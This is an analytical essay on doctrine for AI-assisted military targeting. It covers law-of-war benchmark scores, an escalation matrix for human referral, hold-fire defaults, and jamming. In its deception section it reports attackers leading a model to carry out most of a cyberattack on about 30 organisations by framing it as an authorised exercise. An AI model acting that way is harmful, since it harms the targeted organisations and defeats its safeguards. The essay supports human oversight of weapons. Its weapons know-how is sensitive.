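Newer models did fairly well on a different test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with problems such as human shields and protected cultural sites. In decisions that tested legal compliance, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. If a plan involved ten such decisions and errors were independent, a model with a 92% compliance rate would still make at least one unlawful recommendation in 57% of plans (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

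Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on portable hardware, complied only 31.0% of the time. Performance also fell when the researchers compressed models to fit smaller devices or removed information from the scenarios. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. A drone that has lost contact can use only the computer it carries, so the model it relies on when nobody can supervise it may be much worse than the one at headquarters.

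*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and also found critical gaps. All these results will soon be out of date, so a force would need to repeat the tests on the exact model and hardware it plans to use.

### A loitering munition near a village

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a brigade sends one to search a five-kilometre square for rocket launchers for 30 minutes. The enemy jams its link after ten minutes. Ten minutes later, the drone detects a launcher 300 metres from a village that the order does not mention.

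None of the frameworks discusses this exact case. The table shows what their rules seem to imply if the launcher stays in the square and if it drives 500 metres outside it.

| Approach | Launcher inside the square | Launcher outside the square |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Deveraux | Attack, if the order permits it | Do not pursue; return or self-destruct if no target remains |
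| Hepworth and colleagues | Attack, if it fits the commander's intent and constraints | Possibly pursue, if the intent clearly requires it |
| Annett and Giordano | Hold fire, if the village triggers a human checkpoint | Hold fire |
| Amoroso and colleagues | Hold fire, because nobody can intervene | Hold fire |
| Stumborg and colleagues | Depends on the checks before launch | Probably hold fire, because the planned area no longer applies |

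The frameworks agree on much of what should happen before launch. People who understand the munition should set its mission, someone should remain accountable, and the force should be able to reconstruct what happened. They disagree about whether a decision made before launch is still good enough once the communications link fails. Deveraux would allow some weapons to keep attacking without the link if they stay within their limits. Amoroso and colleagues start from a standard that requires people to be able to intervene in time. Hepworth and colleagues go further than Deveraux by allowing a machine to exceed a limit when it cannot ask for permission.

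Holding fire is the better choice here. The planners did not consider the village, and the munition cannot check with anyone who might know whether people are near the launcher. Attacking would be the better choice over empty desert, where a launcher could kill soldiers and an attack would endanger few civilians. Planners could make that distinction before launch by marking a no-attack zone around every settlement. They should also mark a safe place for the munition to destroy itself, since it could otherwise explode over the houses the zone protects.

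Holding fire is risky because the launcher may fire on the brigade. An enemy who learned the rule could also jam the link and park launchers beside villages. The brigade would then need another way to stop them, such as a crewed aircraft or a relay drone that restores contact with an officer.

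## How could an escalation matrix be written into doctrine?

An armed force could start with the 45-cell matrix that the 2026 article on The Cove left empty, and turn each cell into a line of doctrine. The matrix combines five phases of targeting (surveillance, target development, target acquisition, engagement and assessment of effects), three tempos (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for the AI (supporting a decision, recommending an action, or recommending an action and carrying it out).

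Some cells of the matrix are easy to fill. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies suggests giving software more latitude to gather and classify intelligence, but requiring immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. Under that division, software could sort sensor data at any tempo of combat.

The engagement cells are harder, because the grid leaves out what the target is and who is nearby. A single cell covers both a missile diving on a ship and a vehicle parked beside a school, if both are time-sensitive and the AI would carry out the attack. Splitting every cell by four types of target would produce 180 cells, far too many for a crew to learn. Writing one row for each common situation, then using the 45 cells as a checklist to find situations the rows miss, would be more practical.

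### Filling in a row

In an invented example, a drone finds a rocket launcher in open country and software recommends attacking it. The escalation matrix row for that situation needs seven entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two sensors show a launcher inside the approved area and more than 1 km from any building |
| Decider | Brigade commander |
| Deputy | Brigade operations officer, after 90 seconds |
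| Time limit | 3 minutes from recommendation to order |
| Evidence required | Image less than 2 minutes old; checks for friendly units and no-strike sites |
| Default on expiry | Hold fire and keep tracking |
| Record | Who decided, which evidence they opened, the software version and the time of each step |

The trigger must be based on things the crew or the software can measure, which rules out a phrase like "suspicious vehicle". The deputy also needs enough time to decide. If the commander has the first 90 seconds and sending the order takes 30, the deputy has 60 seconds to decide. If the evidence checks take 70 seconds, the deputy must start them while the commander is still in charge.

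The Pentagon already escalates some administrative requests that go unanswered past a time limit. A memorandum released in October 2026 requires every barrier to approving counter-drone systems to have an owner, a timeline and an escalation path, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). If the approving authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office. The memorandum covers permission to use equipment, not individual shots, but it addresses a case that existing firing rules mostly leave open, in which a superior is in contact but hasn't answered.

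### When to refer a decision upward

Referral gives a better-placed commander the chance to prevent a mistake, but it takes time. Let *e₀* be the chance that the lower decider wrongly engages, *e₁* the same chance for the higher decider, and *H* the harm a wrongful engagement would do. Let *d* be the added chance that the delay lets the threat succeed, and *L* the loss if it does. On average, referral prevents harm of (*e₀* − *e₁*)*H* and costs *dL*, so the rule is:

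refer if (*e₀* − *e₁*)*H* > *dL*

The table applies it to two illustrative cases, measuring harm and loss in lives.

| | Missile closing on a ship | Vehicle near a school |
|---|---|---|
| Lower decider's chance of error (*e₀*) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Higher decider's chance of error (*e₁*) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Harm from a wrongful engagement (*H*) | 2 | 50 |
| Added chance that the threat succeeds (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
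| Loss if it succeeds (*L*) | 300 | 5 |
| Harm prevented by referral | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| Cost of referral | 150 | 1 |
| **Result** | **Do not refer** | **Refer** |

For the ship, a mistaken shot might hit a friendly jet with two people aboard. Referral would be worthwhile only if the delay raised the chance of the missile hitting the ship by less than one in 15,000. The result for the vehicle is less robust. If the vehicle threatened 20 soldiers instead of five, referral would cause 4 deaths on average and prevent only 3.5, so the officer on the spot should decide.

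At sea, whether referral is worthwhile can depend on who might be killed and how much time is left. If the track might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, like the one the Vincennes shot down, referral would prevent 2.9 deaths on average. It would be worthwhile if it added less than about one percentage point to the chance of losing the ship. A quick call early in a four-minute approach might stay under that limit, but one made ten seconds before impact would not.

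Researchers have long used similar reasoning for software that shares decisions with people. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes office assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group for more than six months. The software weighed how much better a person's decision might be against the harm of waiting for it. An earlier version failed badly because it handed over a decision once and then waited, and people did not always respond. The later version planned a sequence of steps, which could include announcing a delay to gain more time.

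A ship can also gain time by turning away or launching decoys while the captain considers an unidentified track. Late meetings do little harm, so the office trial supports planning a sequence but not any particular time limit. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same kind of test for software that can pay to consult an expert. A consultation is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee.

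### What the rule leaves out

Staff should apply the legal tests first and use the rule only to choose between lawful options, because no calculation can make an unlawful attack lawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what that duty requires when a weapon selects the target. An attack is also unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, even if waiting for approval would have serious consequences. Scerri and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem of keeping calculations from overriding prohibitions, and let users forbid particular actions whatever the software calculated.

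The rule also depends on the higher commander making fewer mistakes. A general who sees the same screen as the battery commander may be no better at spotting an error, in which case referral only adds delay. The rule also gives every life equal weight and leaves out the risk of a wider war, so acts reserved for political leaders should go up the chain regardless of the result of the calculation.

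The biggest practical problem is that nobody knows the error rates precisely. Staff should try low and high estimates for each row and look more closely at any row where the answer changes. They should do this while writing the matrix because a crew under attack won't have time for the calculations.

Some researchers would adjust a machine's authority continuously instead of fixing it in rows. In a model by Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, the AI's authority rises with trust and shared awareness and falls with uncertainty:

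rate of change = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

In one simulation, a staff weighed the civilian harm from a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The starting values were 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, so the AI's authority initially grew at a rate of +0.18. This growth came from trust, because uncertainty exactly cancelled the contribution from awareness. Later in the simulation, trust collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority.

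A sum like this is flawed because a high trust score can offset poor information. A matrix can avoid that by listing conditions that must all hold. If the image is too old, the launcher row does not permit an attack, however much the commander trusts the software. Fixed conditions also let a crew know at any moment what the machine may do.

### A sample matrix

The eight rows below are invented and would need testing. The "Refer to" column lists the officer who takes over if the decider thinks someone more senior should decide, and the time limit includes the time that officer takes. Every row would require the same kind of record as the launcher example.

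| Trigger | Decider (deputy) | Refer to | Time limit | Evidence required | Default on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile closing on a ship | Captain, by setting limits for automatic defences beforehand (air-defence officer) | Nobody before firing | The missile's approach | Speed, height and course meet the criteria; no friendly track | Fire |
| Group of small drones closing on a base | Air-defence officer (shift deputy) | Base commander | 20 seconds | Course of the group; friendly drones accounted for | Fire inside the closed zone, hold outside it |
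| Unidentified aircraft that may have a crew | Captain (executive officer) | Area air defence commander | 60 seconds | Height and course; state of IFF; reply to radio warnings | Hold fire, keep warning and tracking |
| Launcher in open country | Brigade commander (operations officer) | Division commander | 3 minutes | Recent image; friendly units and no-strike sites checked | Hold fire, keep tracking |
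| Vehicle near a school | Division commander (deputy commander) | Joint force commander | 10 minutes | Two independent sources; recent video; legal advice | Hold fire, keep tracking |
| Fixed target with an outdated record | Joint force commander (deputy commander) | Defence minister | Next planning cycle | New image; a source outside the target database | Remove from that day's list |
| Software ranks a target list | Head of targeting (deputy) | Joint force commander | 2 hours | Ranking instructions; a sample of low-ranked targets | Keep the previous list |
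| Reserved act, such as striking a warning radar | Head of government (legal successor) | Nobody | Set for each operation | Military, legal and diplomatic advice | Hold fire |

A situation can move from one row to another. If the unidentified aircraft launches a missile, the ship may fire on the missile under the first row, while the decision about the aircraft stays with the captain. The captain keeps the right to defend the ship under the matrix, and so can act before the 60 seconds are up.

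Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that doctrine covers who may choose among the options, but not which options software lets through. The row on ranking responds to that gap. Looking at some low-ranked targets helps a little, but a sample of 20 from 2,000 covers only 1% of them, so the row also requires the ranking instructions.

### Hold fire or proceed?

A time limit may expire before anyone has judged the target. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher on authority in autonomous systems, argues in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a system should then hold fire. Before any high-stakes action, it would wait for a fixed period and abort if no authorisation arrived. Otherwise, a fast system can finish an attack before its supervisor can object, and the commander has to answer for a decision they never made.

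Holding fire is also preferable as the default because a force can often find a target again but cannot undo a strike. If the default were to proceed, a commander who was unsure about a target could let the time limit expire, and the attack would go ahead without their explicit approval.

Holding fire can also lead to deaths, most obviously when a missile is incoming. Staff can compare the two defaults by estimating how many people would die on average under each if nobody answered. Suppose the missile has an 80% chance of hitting a ship and killing all 300 people aboard, and firing has a 2% chance of killing two friendly aircrew. Holding fire would lead to 240 deaths on average, and firing to 0.04. For the vehicle near the school, suppose it has a 40% chance of killing five soldiers, and a strike has a 10% chance of wrongly killing 50 people. Holding fire would then lead to two deaths on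 average, and firing to five.

Incoming munitions therefore deserve an exception. Deveraux also separates missile defence from other autonomous weapons, describing it as teamwork between people and machines. But the exception should not depend only on how the software labels a track, because that label was wrong when a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003. A track that could be a crewed aircraft belongs in the third row, and permission to fire automatically should lapse at a set time unless the captain renews it.

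A battery that holds fire can still keep tracking the target, warn nearby units, jam a drone's radio link or move out of range. A good row in the matrix lists these actions, so that the crew doesn't have to think of them when time runs out.

US policy on counter-drone equipment discourages caution. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the October memorandum tells reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. A corrected version from November calls for officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The same idea would be useful in combat records, because commanders who count only wrongful strikes will not see the harm that results from holding fire. But if officers must give reasons only for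 refusals, they have an incentive to approve, so they should have to record reasons for approvals too.

### The Australian checks

The Cove article suggests several procedures that units could try before formal doctrine is ready. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the software's confidence, the name of the model and any warning about its data. The commander repeats each item before authorising the strike. This takes only seconds and makes it harder to miss a warning on a crowded screen, though a tired commander could repeat all four without thinking.

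The data warning is a flag that staff would attach when they don't know where the training data came from, when a partner country supplied the recommendation, or when someone has recently updated the model. As proposed, the flag changes which documents the unit must complete and may trigger a review afterwards, but it does not stop the strike. That is reasonable for a strike on a launcher in a desert but too weak near a school, where the flag should require the commander to find a source that does not depend on the model.

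A second officer would have to agree to strikes above a set threshold. The second approval adds protection only if that officer looks at different evidence, for example by checking live video while the commander checks the intelligence record. The proposal sets no default for when the second officer doesn't answer in time, so the matrix should specify that the strike does not go ahead.

The legal officer would ask five questions:

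- Can the force identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI?
- Is the expected civilian harm still proportionate?
- Where did the recommendation's data come from, and which flags apply?
- Do Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever the partner's standard is?
- What would the commander ask with ten more seconds?

In the article's fictional strike at 2:47 a.m., the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. That leaves six seconds for each of the five questions and its answer, too little to assess civilian harm from scratch. The first four questions would work better if staff drafted answers as soon as a target appeared on the list, so that the legal officer only had to ask what had changed. The last question is the most original, because it gives the commander a chance to name a doubt. If the unit could check that doubt in the time remaining, the commander should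 have it checked.

### Lost communications and jamming

A matrix that works in a quiet headquarters may fail when an enemy interferes with it. If a circling drone loses its link and satellite navigation, it should lose permission to attack, but its software also needs a rule for regaining it. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli recommends that weapons "contract immediately, but recover deliberately".

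Without such a rule, an enemy could manipulate when a drone regains permission to attack. If a jammer let a clean signal through for two seconds in every ten, a drone that regained permission at once would be free to attack for 12 minutes of every hour, in short bursts and with poor information. A drone that needed 30 seconds of continuous clean data would keep holding fire.

The same 30 seconds could lead to the loss of a ship that has only 12 seconds to stop a missile. Oktenli accepts that recovery rules must vary between weapons. A ship's defences might regain permission as soon as a second sensor confirms the track, while a drone near civilians might also need a new order from its operator.

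One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam constantly to protect its launchers. Oktenli replies that leaving permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and would instead let a jammed drone keep doing whatever its remaining evidence supports. It might follow a target, relay data, return to a safe area, or even attack some types of target if several of its own sensors agree. This is the right priority near civilians, even though a launcher may survive to fire.

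### A mass raid

In a large enough raid, the person who wrote the default has made most of the decisions. If 30 drones approach a base at once and the officer in charge needs ten seconds to judge each one, the officer can judge six within a one-minute limit, and the default applies to the other 24.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a language model can answer a query or pass it to a human expert who has a queue. The best threshold for asking the expert depends on the length of the queue. When the simulations raised the penalty for asking, the model sent the expert fewer queries and its own answers became less accurate. An air-defence force faces the same tradeoff with much higher stakes.

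The sample matrix deals with this by letting one officer approve fire on a whole group of drones inside a closed zone. People can then concentrate on the tracks that don't fit, such as one that is slower than the rest or comes from the direction of a friendly base. A commander who expects large raids should close the zone and account for friendly drones before the first attack, because nobody will have time to do it afterwards.

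### Deception

In November 2025, an AI developer disclosed that a model had carried out most of a cyberattack on about 30 organisations. Oktenli describes how state-linked attackers had led the model to treat the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. A matrix that existed only as instructions to a model could fail in the same way. Oktenli would enforce permissions with a separate mechanism at the point of action, ideally anchored in hardware that the AI does not control.

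That mechanism can stop a model that tries to exceed its permissions, but it cannot recognise a false picture of the battlefield on its own. An enemy could send cheap decoys that meet every criterion for automatic fire until the ship ran short of interceptors. The first row should therefore require an alert to the captain when stocks fall below a set level, so that the captain can narrow the criteria. The alert should not automatically stop the firing, since real missiles may be mixed in with the decoys.

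An approval should also lapse if the evidence behind it changes. If a commander approves an attack on a truck and the drone then loses sight of it, the next truck it finds needs a new approval. Oktenli would apply the same rule if the software version or the navigation data changed before the weapon fired.

### Harm from small permitted steps

Each row of the matrix applies to one action at a time, so a series of acceptable actions can add up to something that nobody would have approved. Suppose a brigade must refer any strike expected to kill five or more civilians. It could approve 20 strikes in a day, each expected to kill three, without referring any of them, even though the expected total would be 60 deaths. The matrix therefore needs a limit on the running total as well as on each strike. If the daily limit were 15 expected deaths, the sixth strike would go to the division commander.

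Steps that harm nobody on their own can also be dangerous together. A force may be free to move drones towards a border, switch on a targeting radar and track a neighbour's aircraft, but the neighbour could take all three together as the start of an attack. Near a border, the combination should trigger referral.

### Partners with different rules

In February 2026, more than 200 personnel from Australia, Britain and the United States tested about 30 autonomous capabilities off Australia's east coast. The three navies had shown in earlier exercises that they could control one another's uncrewed systems. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli warns that in a combined force like this, one country's system might fire on a contact while another's held fire. An enemy could use the difference to work out which ships to provoke.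 An ally's system could also draw the United States into a conflict before the two governments had spoken.

Oktenli suggests that each ally publish a profile of what its systems may engage, when they need a person's approval and how to recall them, and that allies agree on a single tested procedure for halting any system in the coalition. The shared halt procedure is easier to defend because it would help even if the countries never agreed on when to fire. Publishing detailed profiles could reveal the systems' limits to an enemy, a risk that worries Oktenli, so allies might exchange the details in secret and publish only the broad categories.

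For strikes on land, partners can usually agree to apply the stricter rule, but doing so in missile defence can be dangerous. If one country's ships need a person to approve every interception and another's can fire automatically, applying the stricter rule to both would leave the whole group more exposed. It would be safer to keep the national rules in separate columns of the matrix and place the ships that can fire automatically closest to the expected threat.

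### Does a table undermine mission command?

Mission command relies on subordinates' initiative, which a table of rules can discourage. Officers may look for the right row instead of thinking about the commander's purpose, or refer decisions upward to protect themselves. Deveraux warns that reserving autonomous weapons for the highest commanders would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon", and would instead vary the level of authority by theatre and type of weapon, as the US Army does for some long-range missiles and scatterable mines.

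A well-written matrix can protect initiative because it states in advance what a subordinate may do without asking. A brigade commander who has authority over launchers in open country does not need to call the division, and a general who wants to intervene has to openly change that row of the matrix. The matrix also sets who decides and by when, but not how to carry out the mission, so the commander can still choose another weapon, delay the attack or call it off. The Cove article ends by reminding officers that they can say no.

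An escalation matrix can't cover every situation, so it also needs a rule for those that match no row. In those situations, a person should decide according to the commander's intent, and a machine should report and hold fire except against incoming munitions. The rules should differ because an officer can understand why the commander wanted a bridge captured and recognize when that reason no longer applies, while the software has only the instructions and data people have given it.

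Annett and Giordano propose a more ambitious solution in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that approving the final strike comes too late, because by then software may have positioned forces and ranked the targets. They would translate the commander's intent into limits and weights that guide the software throughout. Stable goals would stay fixed, while quick reactions would become stronger or weaker as conditions changed.

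Earlier decisions do matter, and the ranking row is meant to cover one of them. But weightings are harder for a crew to check than a row with a name and a time limit. It could also be hard to establish which weighting caused a mistaken strike. A force could use weightings to decide where drones search and still require a named person to approve attacks near civilians.

### Who writes the rows and who changes them?

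The matrix could be divided among three kinds of document. Joint doctrine would define the terms and require all seven entries in every row. It would also set the rules that should not vary between units, such as holding fire by default near civilians. In Australia, the Cove article identifies the doctrine publications on targeting and the law of armed conflict as suitable places for the procedures. In the United States, the closest equivalent would be the joint targeting doctrine.

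Rules of engagement and orders for each operation would fill in the posts, areas and times. These details have to change with the war, and many would be secret. Unit procedures would cover the words operators use, the name of the second officer on each shift, and what to do when a screen fails. Each crew should have a single page with only the matrix rows for its own job.

Someone also has to be responsible for the whole matrix. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to put one organisation in charge of doctrine and training on autonomous weapons, and suggests the US Army's centres for artillery or aviation. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could take over once it is operating.

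The commander above the one requesting a change should approve it if it gives a machine more freedom, with advice from a lawyer and the people who tested the software. A unit could tighten its own rows for strikes on land without approval. It should not do so for missile defence, because an extra check that seems cautious could lead to the loss of the ship. In an emergency, a commander could loosen a row for a fixed period, such as 24 hours, after which the old entry would return automatically.

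The matrix needs a separate rule for software updates. The Cove article proposes that Australia repeat its legal review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a targeting tool. Until the review and new tests are complete, any row that depends on the model could go back to requiring human approval. Even without an update, each row should expire after a year, and US staff could renew the rows alongside the yearly review of the directive on autonomous weapons.

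### Testing the matrix in exercises

Exercises can supply the numbers the referral rule needs. Staff could give a brigade and a division the same 100 recommendations, including some deliberate errors, and count the wrong strikes each approves. If the brigade approves ten and the division three, those counts give first estimates of *e₀* and *e₁*. With only 20 recommendations, the expected counts would be about two and one, which are too close to distinguish skill from luck.

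The exercise should also measure whether people answer in time. If the brigade commander or the deputy responds within three minutes in only 35 of 50 trials, the default applies in the other 15. The force could then lengthen the time limit, add staff or give the authority to someone closer to the fight. Organisers should sometimes remove the commander without warning to see whether the deputy notices.

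In testing, a separate team should play the enemy, and it could jam links in short bursts, feed in decoys and send more drones than the staff can review. Oktenli wants testers to plot what a weapon is permitted to do at each moment of such an attack, because recording only whether the weapon fired would not show if it kept switching between permission and refusal. According to Oktenli, US testing rules already call for electronic attack and deliberately misleading inputs but do not make this record of permissions a standard measurement.

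CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends including autonomous systems in training from the first day, so that doctrine and tactics develop along with the technology. The escalation matrix should also be used in training from the start and revised as the technology develops. If crews in an exercise keep ignoring a row, the organisers should find out why before blaming them. The time limit may be impossible to meet, or the crews may have found a safer way to do the job.
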